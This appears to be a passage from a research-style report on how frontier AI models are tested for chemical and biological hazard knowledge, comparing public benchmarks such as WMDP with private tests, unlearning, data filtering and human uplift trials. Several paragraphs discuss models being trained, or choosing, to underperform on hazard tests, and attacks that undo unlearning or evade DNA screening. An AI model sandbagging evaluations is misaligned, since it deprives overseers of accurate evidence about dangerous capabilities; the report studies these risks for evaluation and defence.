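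According to Epoch AI, the biology section of OpenAI's spring 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini appears to be substantially shorter than the sections for o1 and o3-mini. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* still praised the company for assessing models before it added safeguards and for sharing more details of outside evaluations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* found that the o3 report still lacked some of what Righetti would have wanted, such as a statement of which results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

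The bigger change is in outside testing. The research non-profit METR had o1-preview for six days, from 3 to 9 September 2024. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions as well as the final release candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release work, which was under a confidentiality agreement, but not to publish independent tests of the released model. An outsider with a public question set and the released model was therefore freer to disagree publicly with OpenAI than a partner with early access. No public evidence links these changes to Righetti's critique.

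### Epoch AI's survey of eight developers

Righetti examined one model. In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI looked at the biology tests of eight developers and found that too little information was available for most readers to dispute much.

By Epoch's count, automatically graded benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These shares come from short lists. Epoch counted ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini, so OpenAI's 50% may be two tests. The count also gives a set of a few dozen exam questions the same weight as a trial with human participants.

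Most of the rest were tests whose questions, grading or methods the developers kept private. Ho and Berg wrote that they could do little more than trust the results, even for the companies that disclosed the most. They also wrote that developers have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result would oblige them to add costly safeguards.

Epoch's main example is a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, or 125%. Either the scoring scale goes above 100% or the threshold was impossible to reach, and the system card doesn't give the range of scores. Epoch accepted that a company might hide the marking scheme to avoid helping attackers, but the highest possible score would hardly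 help them. A public benchmark couldn't have settled this dispute, because no set of exam questions measures how much a model helps people make such a plan.

The survey also showed the value of tests that several developers run. Anthropic's trial couldn't show how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of broadly similar ability, would have done on it. Readers could compare the companies' models only on publicly described benchmarks, most of which were already saturated. Outside bodies had compared more models. The UK AI Security Institute tested five in May 2024, and the think tank RAND tested more than 30 in several studies, but two of these evaluations were less helpful because they didn't name the models.

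Epoch still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in switching on its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. It said it was acting as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was that dangerous, though it hadn't shown that it was. Ho and Berg agreed, even though they thought existing tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop such weapons. They also took seriously sceptics' objections that written tests leave out physical skill and laboratory access, but didn't think these removed the risk.

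Righetti and Epoch applied the same reasoning to opposite decisions. High scores prove neither danger nor safety, so they counted against OpenAI's use of them to rule out the High level and supported Anthropic's decision not to rule out the equivalent.

As far as Epoch could tell, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about biology tests. xAI has since started publishing system cards with biology scores. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had published or updated fuller safety policies by July 2026.

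Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek show no clear sign of a similar change, though their publications are harder to track and some may have gone unnoticed. Meta and Reflection AI have partly filled the gap for Alibaba and DeepSeek by including some of those companies' models in their own comparisons. Both testers are competitors, so their results call for caution, but anyone can check their WMDP scores. Independent trackers have also appeared, including one from the start-up Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Most of the examples the article reports concern how models behave as agents, such as whether they cheat on tasks, so the tracker is of little help in settling a dispute over hazardous knowledge.

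### How developers can answer

Developers can reply that an outside score is wrong because the outsider tested the model badly, and they are often right. When SecureBio ran two of its biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet did better than almost every other model on those they answered. Their raw scores would have ranked two of the strongest models far too low. Similarly, METR got large gains from o1-preview by making small changes to the software around the model, and told OpenAI that its results probably underestimated what the model could do.

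Poor elicitation nearly always lowers a score, so it can explain why an outsider found a model weaker than the developer did, but such a finding rarely threatens a rule-out claim. If an outsider gets a higher score than the developer, the developer probably didn't elicit its own model's full ability. Exceptions include cases where a model with internet access finds the published answers or the outsider grades too generously. The objection that an outsider elicited the model poorly also fails against a critic like Righetti, who used the developer's own scores.

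Developers are also partly responsible for weak outside tests because, as Charnock and colleagues argue, they often give evaluators too little access and time. A company that gives testers six days can't fairly complain that the test was too short.

The other reply is that public questions miss the routes to harm that the developer worries about. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), a team that included academics and staff of two developers, Cohere and Mistral, make the scientific case for this in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They argue that getting information is an early step in making a biological weapon. An attacker must still obtain materials, produce the agent in a laboratory and release it, and they found no study linking better information from a language model to success in those later steps. They recommend studying the whole process rather than focusing on models' knowledge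 of biology.

Peppin and colleagues' review of the evidence is now old. It covers four studies of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, three of which compared people using a model with people using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 participants and OpenAI's study of 100 found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without fully disclosing its methods or the result's statistical significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Newer models may well differ, but the argument about the missing steps doesn't depend on which model is tested.

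Developers have since made related points about tests in general. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models as chatbots that answer one question at a time. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. For example, someone might get harmful help by gradually changing the context over a long conversation. Outside researchers largely agree. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results very informative beyond the settings of the test.

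The point about threat models is a good answer to the claim that a high WMDP score proves a model dangerous, but it is a poor defence of a rule-out claim, because a benchmark that misses the important routes to harm can't show that a model is safe on them. A developer that dismisses the public questions when its model's score is high therefore can't cite them when the score is low. If the same objection applied to all its benchmarks, Google DeepMind would have been left with about a fifth of its biology tests in Epoch's survey.

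### Whether companies act on outside findings

Even a well-founded dispute may change nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues tried to measure how often developers act on what outsiders find. The study covers all kinds of third-party testing of advanced models, not only public hazard benchmarks.

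The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 as adverse, meaning that the findings concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety policies. They then looked for a public response to each of 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

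For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly described as a response to the finding. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

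Because the study counts only explicitly attributed responses, its 86% figure measures public accountability and probably overestimates how often companies do nothing. A company might fix a flaw quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or because admitting the problem would be embarrassing. If half of the 154 findings led to unannounced fixes, the true share without a response would be 43%, but the study would still report 86%. For example, OpenAI's move away from its 2024 claim about novices removed the reason for Righetti's complaint, but it wouldn't count as a response to him under the Belfer Center definition because the company doesn't appear to have credited him.

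Timing may also inflate the figure, since developers had at most a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. The researchers also had to judge what was adverse, significant and proportionate, and a company might disagree. Casper, one of the researchers who worked with Charnock, has argued elsewhere for wider outside access to models. That is no reason to reject the numbers, but other people should repeat the classification.

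Some omissions make the record look better than it is, because the researchers could count only published findings and some contracts let a developer keep a bad result private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, describes one such exit clause, which can reduce the public account to a statement that a review took place. A company that used such a clause would add nothing to the 154. An academic who runs WMDP on a released model has signed no such contract, so the developer can't use one to keep the result private.

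*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends publishing the developer's response alongside the evaluator's findings, with sensitive details removed. If a benchmark result is disputed, this response could be as short as a paragraph saying whether the company accepts the score, which set-up it used and whether the result changes its risk rating.

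## How public question sets stop measuring what they should

A developer and an outsider can agree on a model's score and both misread it. A question set can become too easy to distinguish between models, models can guess its answers from the wording or memorise them, and developers can train models to answer incorrectly. Faults that raise a hazard score make a model look more dangerous than it is. Faults that lower the score are much worse for anyone checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

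### Scores near the ceiling

The table gives score histories for WMDP, VCT and ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's public collection of biology tests, which also includes Cloning Scenarios and LitQA.

| Benchmark | Scores, oldest model first | Human experts | Who can get the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Yi-34B 75.3%, o1 about 87%, Grok 4.6 90.0% | About 60% | Anyone |
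| WMDP, cybersecurity | Mixtral-8x7B 52.0%, Llama 4 Maverick 70.5%, Grok 4.6 90.1% | – | Anyone |
| ProtocolQA | GPT-4o 57.4%, o1-preview 81% | About 79% | Anyone |
| VCT | o1 35%, o3 43.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 48%, GPT-5.5 52.0% | 22.1% | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |

The WMDP scores for o1 and for human experts come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and the VCT score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the tracker TakeOverBench. Testers used different settings. The earliest WMDP scores are for open-weight models that trailed the closed models of the time, so the early rise looks steeper than it was.

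Models can pass the human baseline on a benchmark before the benchmark saturates. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's tests, Cai says GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist on VCT. Later models kept improving, because a score of 22% leaves a lot of room above it. On the WMDP biology questions, o1 scored about 87% in late 2024 and Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in August 2026, slightly less than its predecessor. Over much of the same period, the VCT scores in the table rose by 17 points. Models were evidently still getting better at hazardous biology, but their WMDP scores had almost no room left to rise.

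WMDP's real ceiling may also be below 100%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, prints a WMDP question about why historians struggle to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Options A and C both look reasonable, and option D is "Both A and C", but the key accepts only A. If one question in 20 had a doubtful key like this, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 95%, and Grok 4.6 would be five points from the ceiling instead of ten.

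RAND's Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, looked for the tasks that are still informative. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. In a common version of the theory,

> P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where P is the chance of a right answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question divides strong models from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about ability is a² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of being right. At P = 0.98, it is about a thirteenth of that, so a tester would need 13 easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question.

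Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of hard tasks still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk, and an average over the whole benchmark can hide such gains. Suppose every model answers the same 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and on the other 100 an older model gets 30 right and a newer one gets 60. Their totals are 93% and 96%, although the newer model scored twice as high on the hard questions.

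This suggests a simple remedy for a public set. Anyone can run several models on it, find the questions that some still get right and others get wrong, and report the results on those questions separately. Outsiders can't do this from published totals, which is another reason for developers to release their models' answers to each question.

Few public question sets still separate the strongest models in late 2026. Scores on the WMDP biology questions differ between small and large models, ranging from 78.1% to 86.4% in Meta's comparison, but they barely differ among the leaders. On the cybersecurity questions, Grok 4.6 scored 6.9 points higher than Grok 4.5, which used up about two-fifths of the remaining room for improvement. On the chemistry questions, Beam and the best open-weight model were almost 16 points apart in Reflection AI's comparison, and Grok 4.6 scored 85.3%. On ProtocolQA,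 o1-preview had reached the expert level by September 2024. Epoch AI noted that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skills had saturated, and that it was hard to know what this implied for the risk.

Scores have more room to rise on VCT than on any of these, but outsiders need permission to use it. The top models can also score close together, well below 100%, on other tests with restricted questions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, five open-weight models scored about 60%, all within one point of each other.

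SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay defending benchmarks, accepts that they usually last only a few model generations. Testers can still keep a continuous record if they run the old and new benchmarks on some of the same models, but they have little time to study how good any one benchmark is before they have to replace it. A saturated benchmark can still show that a small model is well behind, or expose a developer that reports an implausibly low score for a large one.

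### Answers that give themselves away

People who write multiple-choice questions tend to make the right answer longer and more careful than the wrong ones. Suppose three options about cold dough read "It dies", "It melts" and "It turns sour", and the fourth reads "It rises more slowly, because yeast is less active at low temperatures". A reader who has never baked would pick the fourth without seeing the question.

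O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option on every WMDP biology question scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then gave three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Leaked answers probably don't explain these scores, because Llama 3.3's reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

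All three models got the same 405 questions right, 31.81% of the total. If each had been right on an independent random set of roughly half the questions, they would have shared only about 180 correct answers, so the models were responding to the same features of the options. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust.

They measured the effect on three 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained themselves, one on ordinary data and two on data they had filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed more of the text used in the last stage of training than the weak one did.

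| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

The unfiltered model did 30 points better on the shortcut questions than on the others. Its total of 52.79% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but three larger models scored about as high without seeing the questions. Anyone judging whether a WMDP score is low should therefore compare it with something nearer 50%, which a knowledgeable model can reach by guessing.

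Some of the 405 questions are probably fair. In one example that O'Brien and colleagues print, the right option accurately describes what a viral enzyme does and the others are false. A model that knows the biology can spot the true statement without seeing the question, and WMDP is meant to measure that kind of knowledge. The filter also leaves weaker clues in place, because it keeps any question that at least one of the three models got wrong.

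The same researchers built a stricter version that never shows the model the answer options together. The software puts each option after the question in turn, measures the probability the model assigns to it, corrects for its length and takes the most probable as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions and leaves out the 197 that make no sense in this form, such as those with "All of the above" as an option. The filtered models scored at about chance on it. Like the original WMDP scoring method, it needs the model's probabilities, so outsiders can mostly run it only on open-weight models.

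Practice with the exam format seems to matter much less than the clues do. When O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, each gained only about two points on the 868 questions.

Shortcuts raise WMDP scores, so they can't help a developer make a false rule-out claim. They are a bigger problem when comparing models, because one with better exam technique can seem to know more biology, and when testing whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge, because correct guesses look like remaining knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues studied only the biology questions, so their results can't show how much, if any, of Beam's 62.4% on chemistry comes from clues in the options.

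### Leaked answers and trained failure

The WMDP questions and answers have been online since March 2024, so the training data of any newer model may include them. Memorised answers raise a model's score, which makes the developer look better on most benchmarks but worse on a hazard benchmark, where a high score suggests dangerous knowledge. If Grok 4.6 had memorised 100 of the biology answers, its 90.0% score would overstate its knowledge and make xAI's claim that the model is below the danger threshold look weaker than it should.

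Contamination therefore errs on the side of caution when a developer claims that a single model lacks a dangerous ability, but not when the developer claims that a release adds little to existing models. Suppose a new model knows 80% of the answers and scores 80%, while the best existing model knows 76% but scores 84% because it has memorised some answers. The new model scores four points lower, so it appears to add no ability, when it actually knows four points more. A developer can also dismiss any high score as memorisation, and an outsider with only the public questions can't easily prove otherwise.

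SecureBio's remedies are private questions and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete the documents that contain it, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions to another website without it.

A developer that wants a low score can train its model to fail the published questions, for example by rewarding wrong answers or refusals on the 3,668 items, while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. SecureBio's essay treats this as a realistic worry because scores now affect which safety rules apply to a model, and a company could suppress a score while the underlying ability kept growing. No developer seems to have been publicly caught doing this. Models might also underperform without their developer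 intending it if they recognise that they are being tested, and testers cannot conclusively rule this out.

Crude attempts to make a model score low on purpose would be easy to spot. Random guessing on 1,273 questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so a score below about 21% would suggest that the model knows the right answers and avoids them. A more careful developer would aim for an ordinary-looking score, such as 45%. To check for this, an outsider could compare the score with the model's results on related subjects, or reword the questions and see whether the model does better.

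Such a mismatch would not prove bad faith, because developers also have a good reason to lower a WMDP score. The Center for AI Safety designed the benchmark partly as a target for unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model.

### Removing the knowledge behind the score

Li and colleagues released an unlearning method called RMU with the benchmark. RMU works on a model's activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads. It trains the model further to minimise

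> total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is small when the model's activations on hazardous text match a fixed random pattern, scaled up so that later layers can't process it properly. The retain loss is small when its activations on Wikipedia text stay the same as before. The weight α sets the balance between forgetting and preserving other abilities. Training changes only three of the model's layers.

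| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The models' WMDP scores fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their general knowledge barely changed. The method was less precise on closely related topics, and the models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues didn't try it on chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would be worth the loss of general ability.

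A model's score on a public hazard benchmark can fall without the model losing the hazardous knowledge, so it is important to test it on withheld questions too. Li and colleagues excluded 122 biology questions from the public WMDP set because they considered them too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B on both sets before and after RMU, and each time its accuracy was similar on the two. They hadn't trained on the WMDP questions. For biology they used the papers behind the questions, which is a reason to expect the effect to spread across the subject. If a developer trained its model on the public questions alone, the public score could fall while the withheld score stayed high, so a held-out test can catch some gaming that a public set can't.

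The evidence is limited to one small model, one method and one subject. Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read answers from the edited models' activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. They then tried an automated attack that searches for text to get past a model's defences, though on only one question from each of two subjects. The attack got answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours.

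### Whether removal lasts

Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU might hide knowledge more than erase it, because it changes so few layers. They left attacks that retrain the model outside their main threat model because the company behind a closed model can apply unlearning just before deployment. They noted that this reasoning doesn't cover open-weight models.

Later work confirmed that this gap was serious. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing protections on open-weight models with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Some protections can fail even without an attacker. Circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a business might do for innocent reasons.

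In one study, developers kept hazardous knowledge out of their models from the start by filtering the training data. Software discarded documents that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. In a weaker version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. The strong filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. They still resisted learning the hazardous material after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

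Models trained on filtered data still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract before each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the text may not need the model much.

Test-taking shortcuts can make this kind of research hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their filtered models false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later, but the models' WMDP scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the answer options.

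Other kinds of models have the same problem. The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then retrained it on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to predict which virus variants escape the immune system (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

A low WMDP score for an open-weight model therefore describes the model only as released. To support a rule-out claim, the developer should also report the score after a serious attempt to restore the knowledge through retraining, and state how many steps and what data the attempt used. Anyone can repeat such a test on an open-weight model, though they must apply for access to the biology papers that accompany WMDP. Meta retrained none of the models in its comparison, so its scores for Code World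 Model don't show whether retraining could restore hazardous knowledge.

### Whether scores predict help in a laboratory

Even an unsaturated test with no clues to the answers and no leaked answers might measure something that makes little difference to an attacker. Checking this directly requires giving people a model and watching what they can do with it.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the largest such trial in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone, then gave them laboratory tasks that stand in for parts of the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the group with models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without. Chan and colleagues add that the people with models made modestly more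 progress on intermediate steps.

The models available in mid-2025 had already scored about twice the virologists' average on VCT. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a considerable gap between what digital benchmarks suggested models could do and what they achieved in the laboratory. It says the result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

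The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group succeeded. With groups of about 77 and 76, the margin of error on the difference runs from about nine points in favour of the internet group to six points in favour of the group with models, so the data are consistent with models nearly doubling a novice's chance of success. A trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if models raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Active Site presents the result as a snapshot of mid-2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

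The gap is much smaller for work on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of on-screen biosecurity tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. According to another analysis they cite, researchers overstate how much hands-on skill a novice needs, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. Chan and colleagues conclude that models currently help more with digital tasks than with physical ones. They warn against comparing effect sizes directly across these studies, which range from written exams to laboratory work. They recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

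How much a model helps probably also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's trial tested only novices.

SecureBio defends benchmarks by ranking types of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, benchmarks, controlled trials with people in laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a large enough trial costs millions and may be out of date within months. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which are less convincing than clinical trials but necessary because nobody can run a trial on every compound.

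SecureBio makes benchmarks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its essay acknowledges that the link between benchmark scores and potential harm is poorly understood and that scores are usually lower bounds on ability. SecureBio considers Active Site's trial the only one so far of sufficient size. It warns that a poorly matched trial can produce a false "no risk" result because its design can't detect the risk.

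Its most useful proposal is to connect the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would study a trial's records to see where the model helped and where it fell short, then check whether benchmark questions on the same steps show the same pattern. If they did, a cheap benchmark could replace the trial for the next model. SecureBio calls such questions "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that predict whether a vaccine will protect someone. Nobody has yet shown that WMDP or VCT scores predict uplift in this way, and a single trial with nine successes provides little data for calibration.

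Active Site's result weakens any argument that a high benchmark score means a model is dangerous. It doesn't directly bear on claims that a low score rules out danger, because the trial tested only strong models. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a model is far worse than wrongly flagging one.

### ABC-Bench, a test of tasks

One response to these weaknesses is to replace questions with practical tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) introduced three such tasks for AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other software. Most of the team work at SecureBio, and one works at Active Site. In Fragment Design, the agent plans pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join together. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join them. In Screening Evasion, it tries to get a DNA order past the checks that manufacturers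 use to spot dangerous sequences. Software scores the results and gives partial credit.

The tasks correspond to steps on one possible route to a hazardous piece of DNA, so together they are better evidence of a model's usefulness than the same number of unconnected questions would be. Liu and colleagues tested eight models ten times on each task and recruited biologists with programming experience for comparison.

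| Test-taker | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 44% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused every time | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, after refusing 58% of attempts | Refused every time | 90% |
| Biologists, average | 33% | 22% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the scores, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 100% is based on fewer than half of its attempts. Every model beat the median biologist on every task it attempted often enough to receive a score.

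The comparison with people is less reliable than the table suggests. Nine to 13 biologists did each task, with up to five hours and a payment of $200. They had to write code, although biologists normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated tool, and some lost marks through programming errors. They also worked from an earlier version of the instructions that contained more hints. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have understated what the experts could do.

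In a laboratory test of one task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a robot, a person passed back any error messages, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is stronger evidence of practical ability than an exam score, though the procedure was routine, the material was harmless, and the person handled the physical setup.

ABC-Bench is already close to saturated on two of its three tasks. Two models scored 100% on Liquid Handling Robot, and several scored above 90% on Fragment Design. On the third task, Screening Evasion, scores still range from 39% to 78% among models that attempt it. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the lack of any published method, which means models have to work one out themselves. The pre-release GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Its results on the task-based tests were strong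 but less conclusive, and it did not surpass other leading models on ABC-Bench.

Developers have cited results on all three tasks in their system cards, but outsiders can see only part of the benchmark. Liu and colleagues print the instructions for Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot and outline the scoring criteria, but they announce no public release of the scoring software or the DNA sequences. An outsider could rebuild those two tasks and run them on any model, but the scores wouldn't be comparable with a developer's because the test would be different. For safety reasons, Liu and colleagues withhold the instructions for Screening Evasion, the task that best separates current models, so outsiders can't attempt to rebuild it.

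## What private tests offer and what they hide

Developers, their contractors and governments give four reasons for using private tests. Some content is too dangerous or too secret to publish, unpublished questions can't leak into training data, private tasks can be harder and closer to real attacks, and selected testers can work on an unreleased model with its safeguards off. These are all good reasons to keep something private, though not always the questions, and they give little reason to withhold the score.

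### Reasons for keeping tests private

The danger is clearest for questions about weapons themselves. Meta keeps private its tests of workflows that lead directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Developers may also lack the data or expertise to test their own models on classified subjects, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share VCT. Government agencies can fill that gap. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST, the standards institute to which it belongs. If an agency writes a test from classified material, readers will never see the questions and have to take the agency's word for the result.

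The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to keep a question set private if experts have already filtered it for release. Li and colleagues removed from WMDP everything a reviewer flagged as sensitive and held back 122 biology questions, so the rest should give an attacker little that a textbook wouldn't. The set has also been online since March 2024 and can no longer be withdrawn. Someone trying to restore hazardous knowledge to an open-weight model could use the public questions to measure progress easily, but a person able to do that could probably write a rough test of their own. The risk is still a strong reason to keep the 122 withheld questions and Meta's most sensitive tests private.

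Private questions also protect against contamination. In May 2026 OpenAI advised evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. CAISI's figures suggest how much this can matter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and 41.7% on PortBench, a private set in which a model rewrites a program in another language. Just over two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had published scores of 79% and 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tests. The models were about four points apart on the public test and 18 points apart on the private one.

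Contamination could explain this, but so could PortBench's difficulty or a weakness of GLM-5.2 at that kind of work. CAISI describes PortBench as uncontaminated, which is plausible because CAISI wrote the questions and has kept them private. Outsiders can't examine the questions to decide between the explanations.

Private tasks can also be more realistic. Meta wrote 12 private hacking templates to test whether a model could carry an attack through to running its own code on a remote machine. Each template can generate many versions with different memory layouts, so a solution memorised from one version shouldn't work on another. But public tests can be realistic too. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an attack they can build from each. Leading models' scores on it still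 differ widely.

Testing an unreleased model with its safeguards off requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving versions of its models with and without safety measures to outside organisations that test hacking and biology capabilities. Some outside testers could also read a model's raw reasoning to look for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. Ordinary customers get neither safeguards-off models nor raw reasoning. This is a reason to restrict access to the model, but not to the test questions. A tester can run a public benchmark on a safeguards-off model and publish the score, and CAISI did something close to this with eight of the nine capability benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 assessment.

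### Tests that developers run

Meta's report on Code World Model is unusual in sorting its chemical and biological tests by openness.

| Meta's category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Public | WMDP (biology and chemistry), LitQA, ProtocolQA, SeqQA, BioLP-Bench |
| Private, dual-use | VCT, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test |
| Private, high-risk | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Meta BioKnowledge Proxy, Meta BioProtocol Proxy |

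Three of the five private tests come from SecureBio. Reflection AI ran them too, so another developer can compare its model with Meta's, allowing for differences between releases. No other developer has used the two tests with Meta's name in the title, so a reader who doubts a score on them can only ask Meta.

Meta's hacking tests also mix public and private material. Besides WMDP, Cybench and the private templates, Meta used ten machines from Hack The Box, a website where people practise breaking into computers. It told each model which kinds of weakness were present, and gave it the answer to any step it failed so it could try the next. None of the four models took over a machine, and on average they completed 41% to 54% of the steps. Anyone can join the website, but to repeat the test they would also need to know which machines Meta chose and what hints it gave.

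Private tests can measure how much a model helps people, which no exam does. In July 2026 a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published one of the largest studies of this kind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts grade them. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Participants needed at least one relevant college course for every subject except nuclear, and all four subjects had a limit on prior knowledge.

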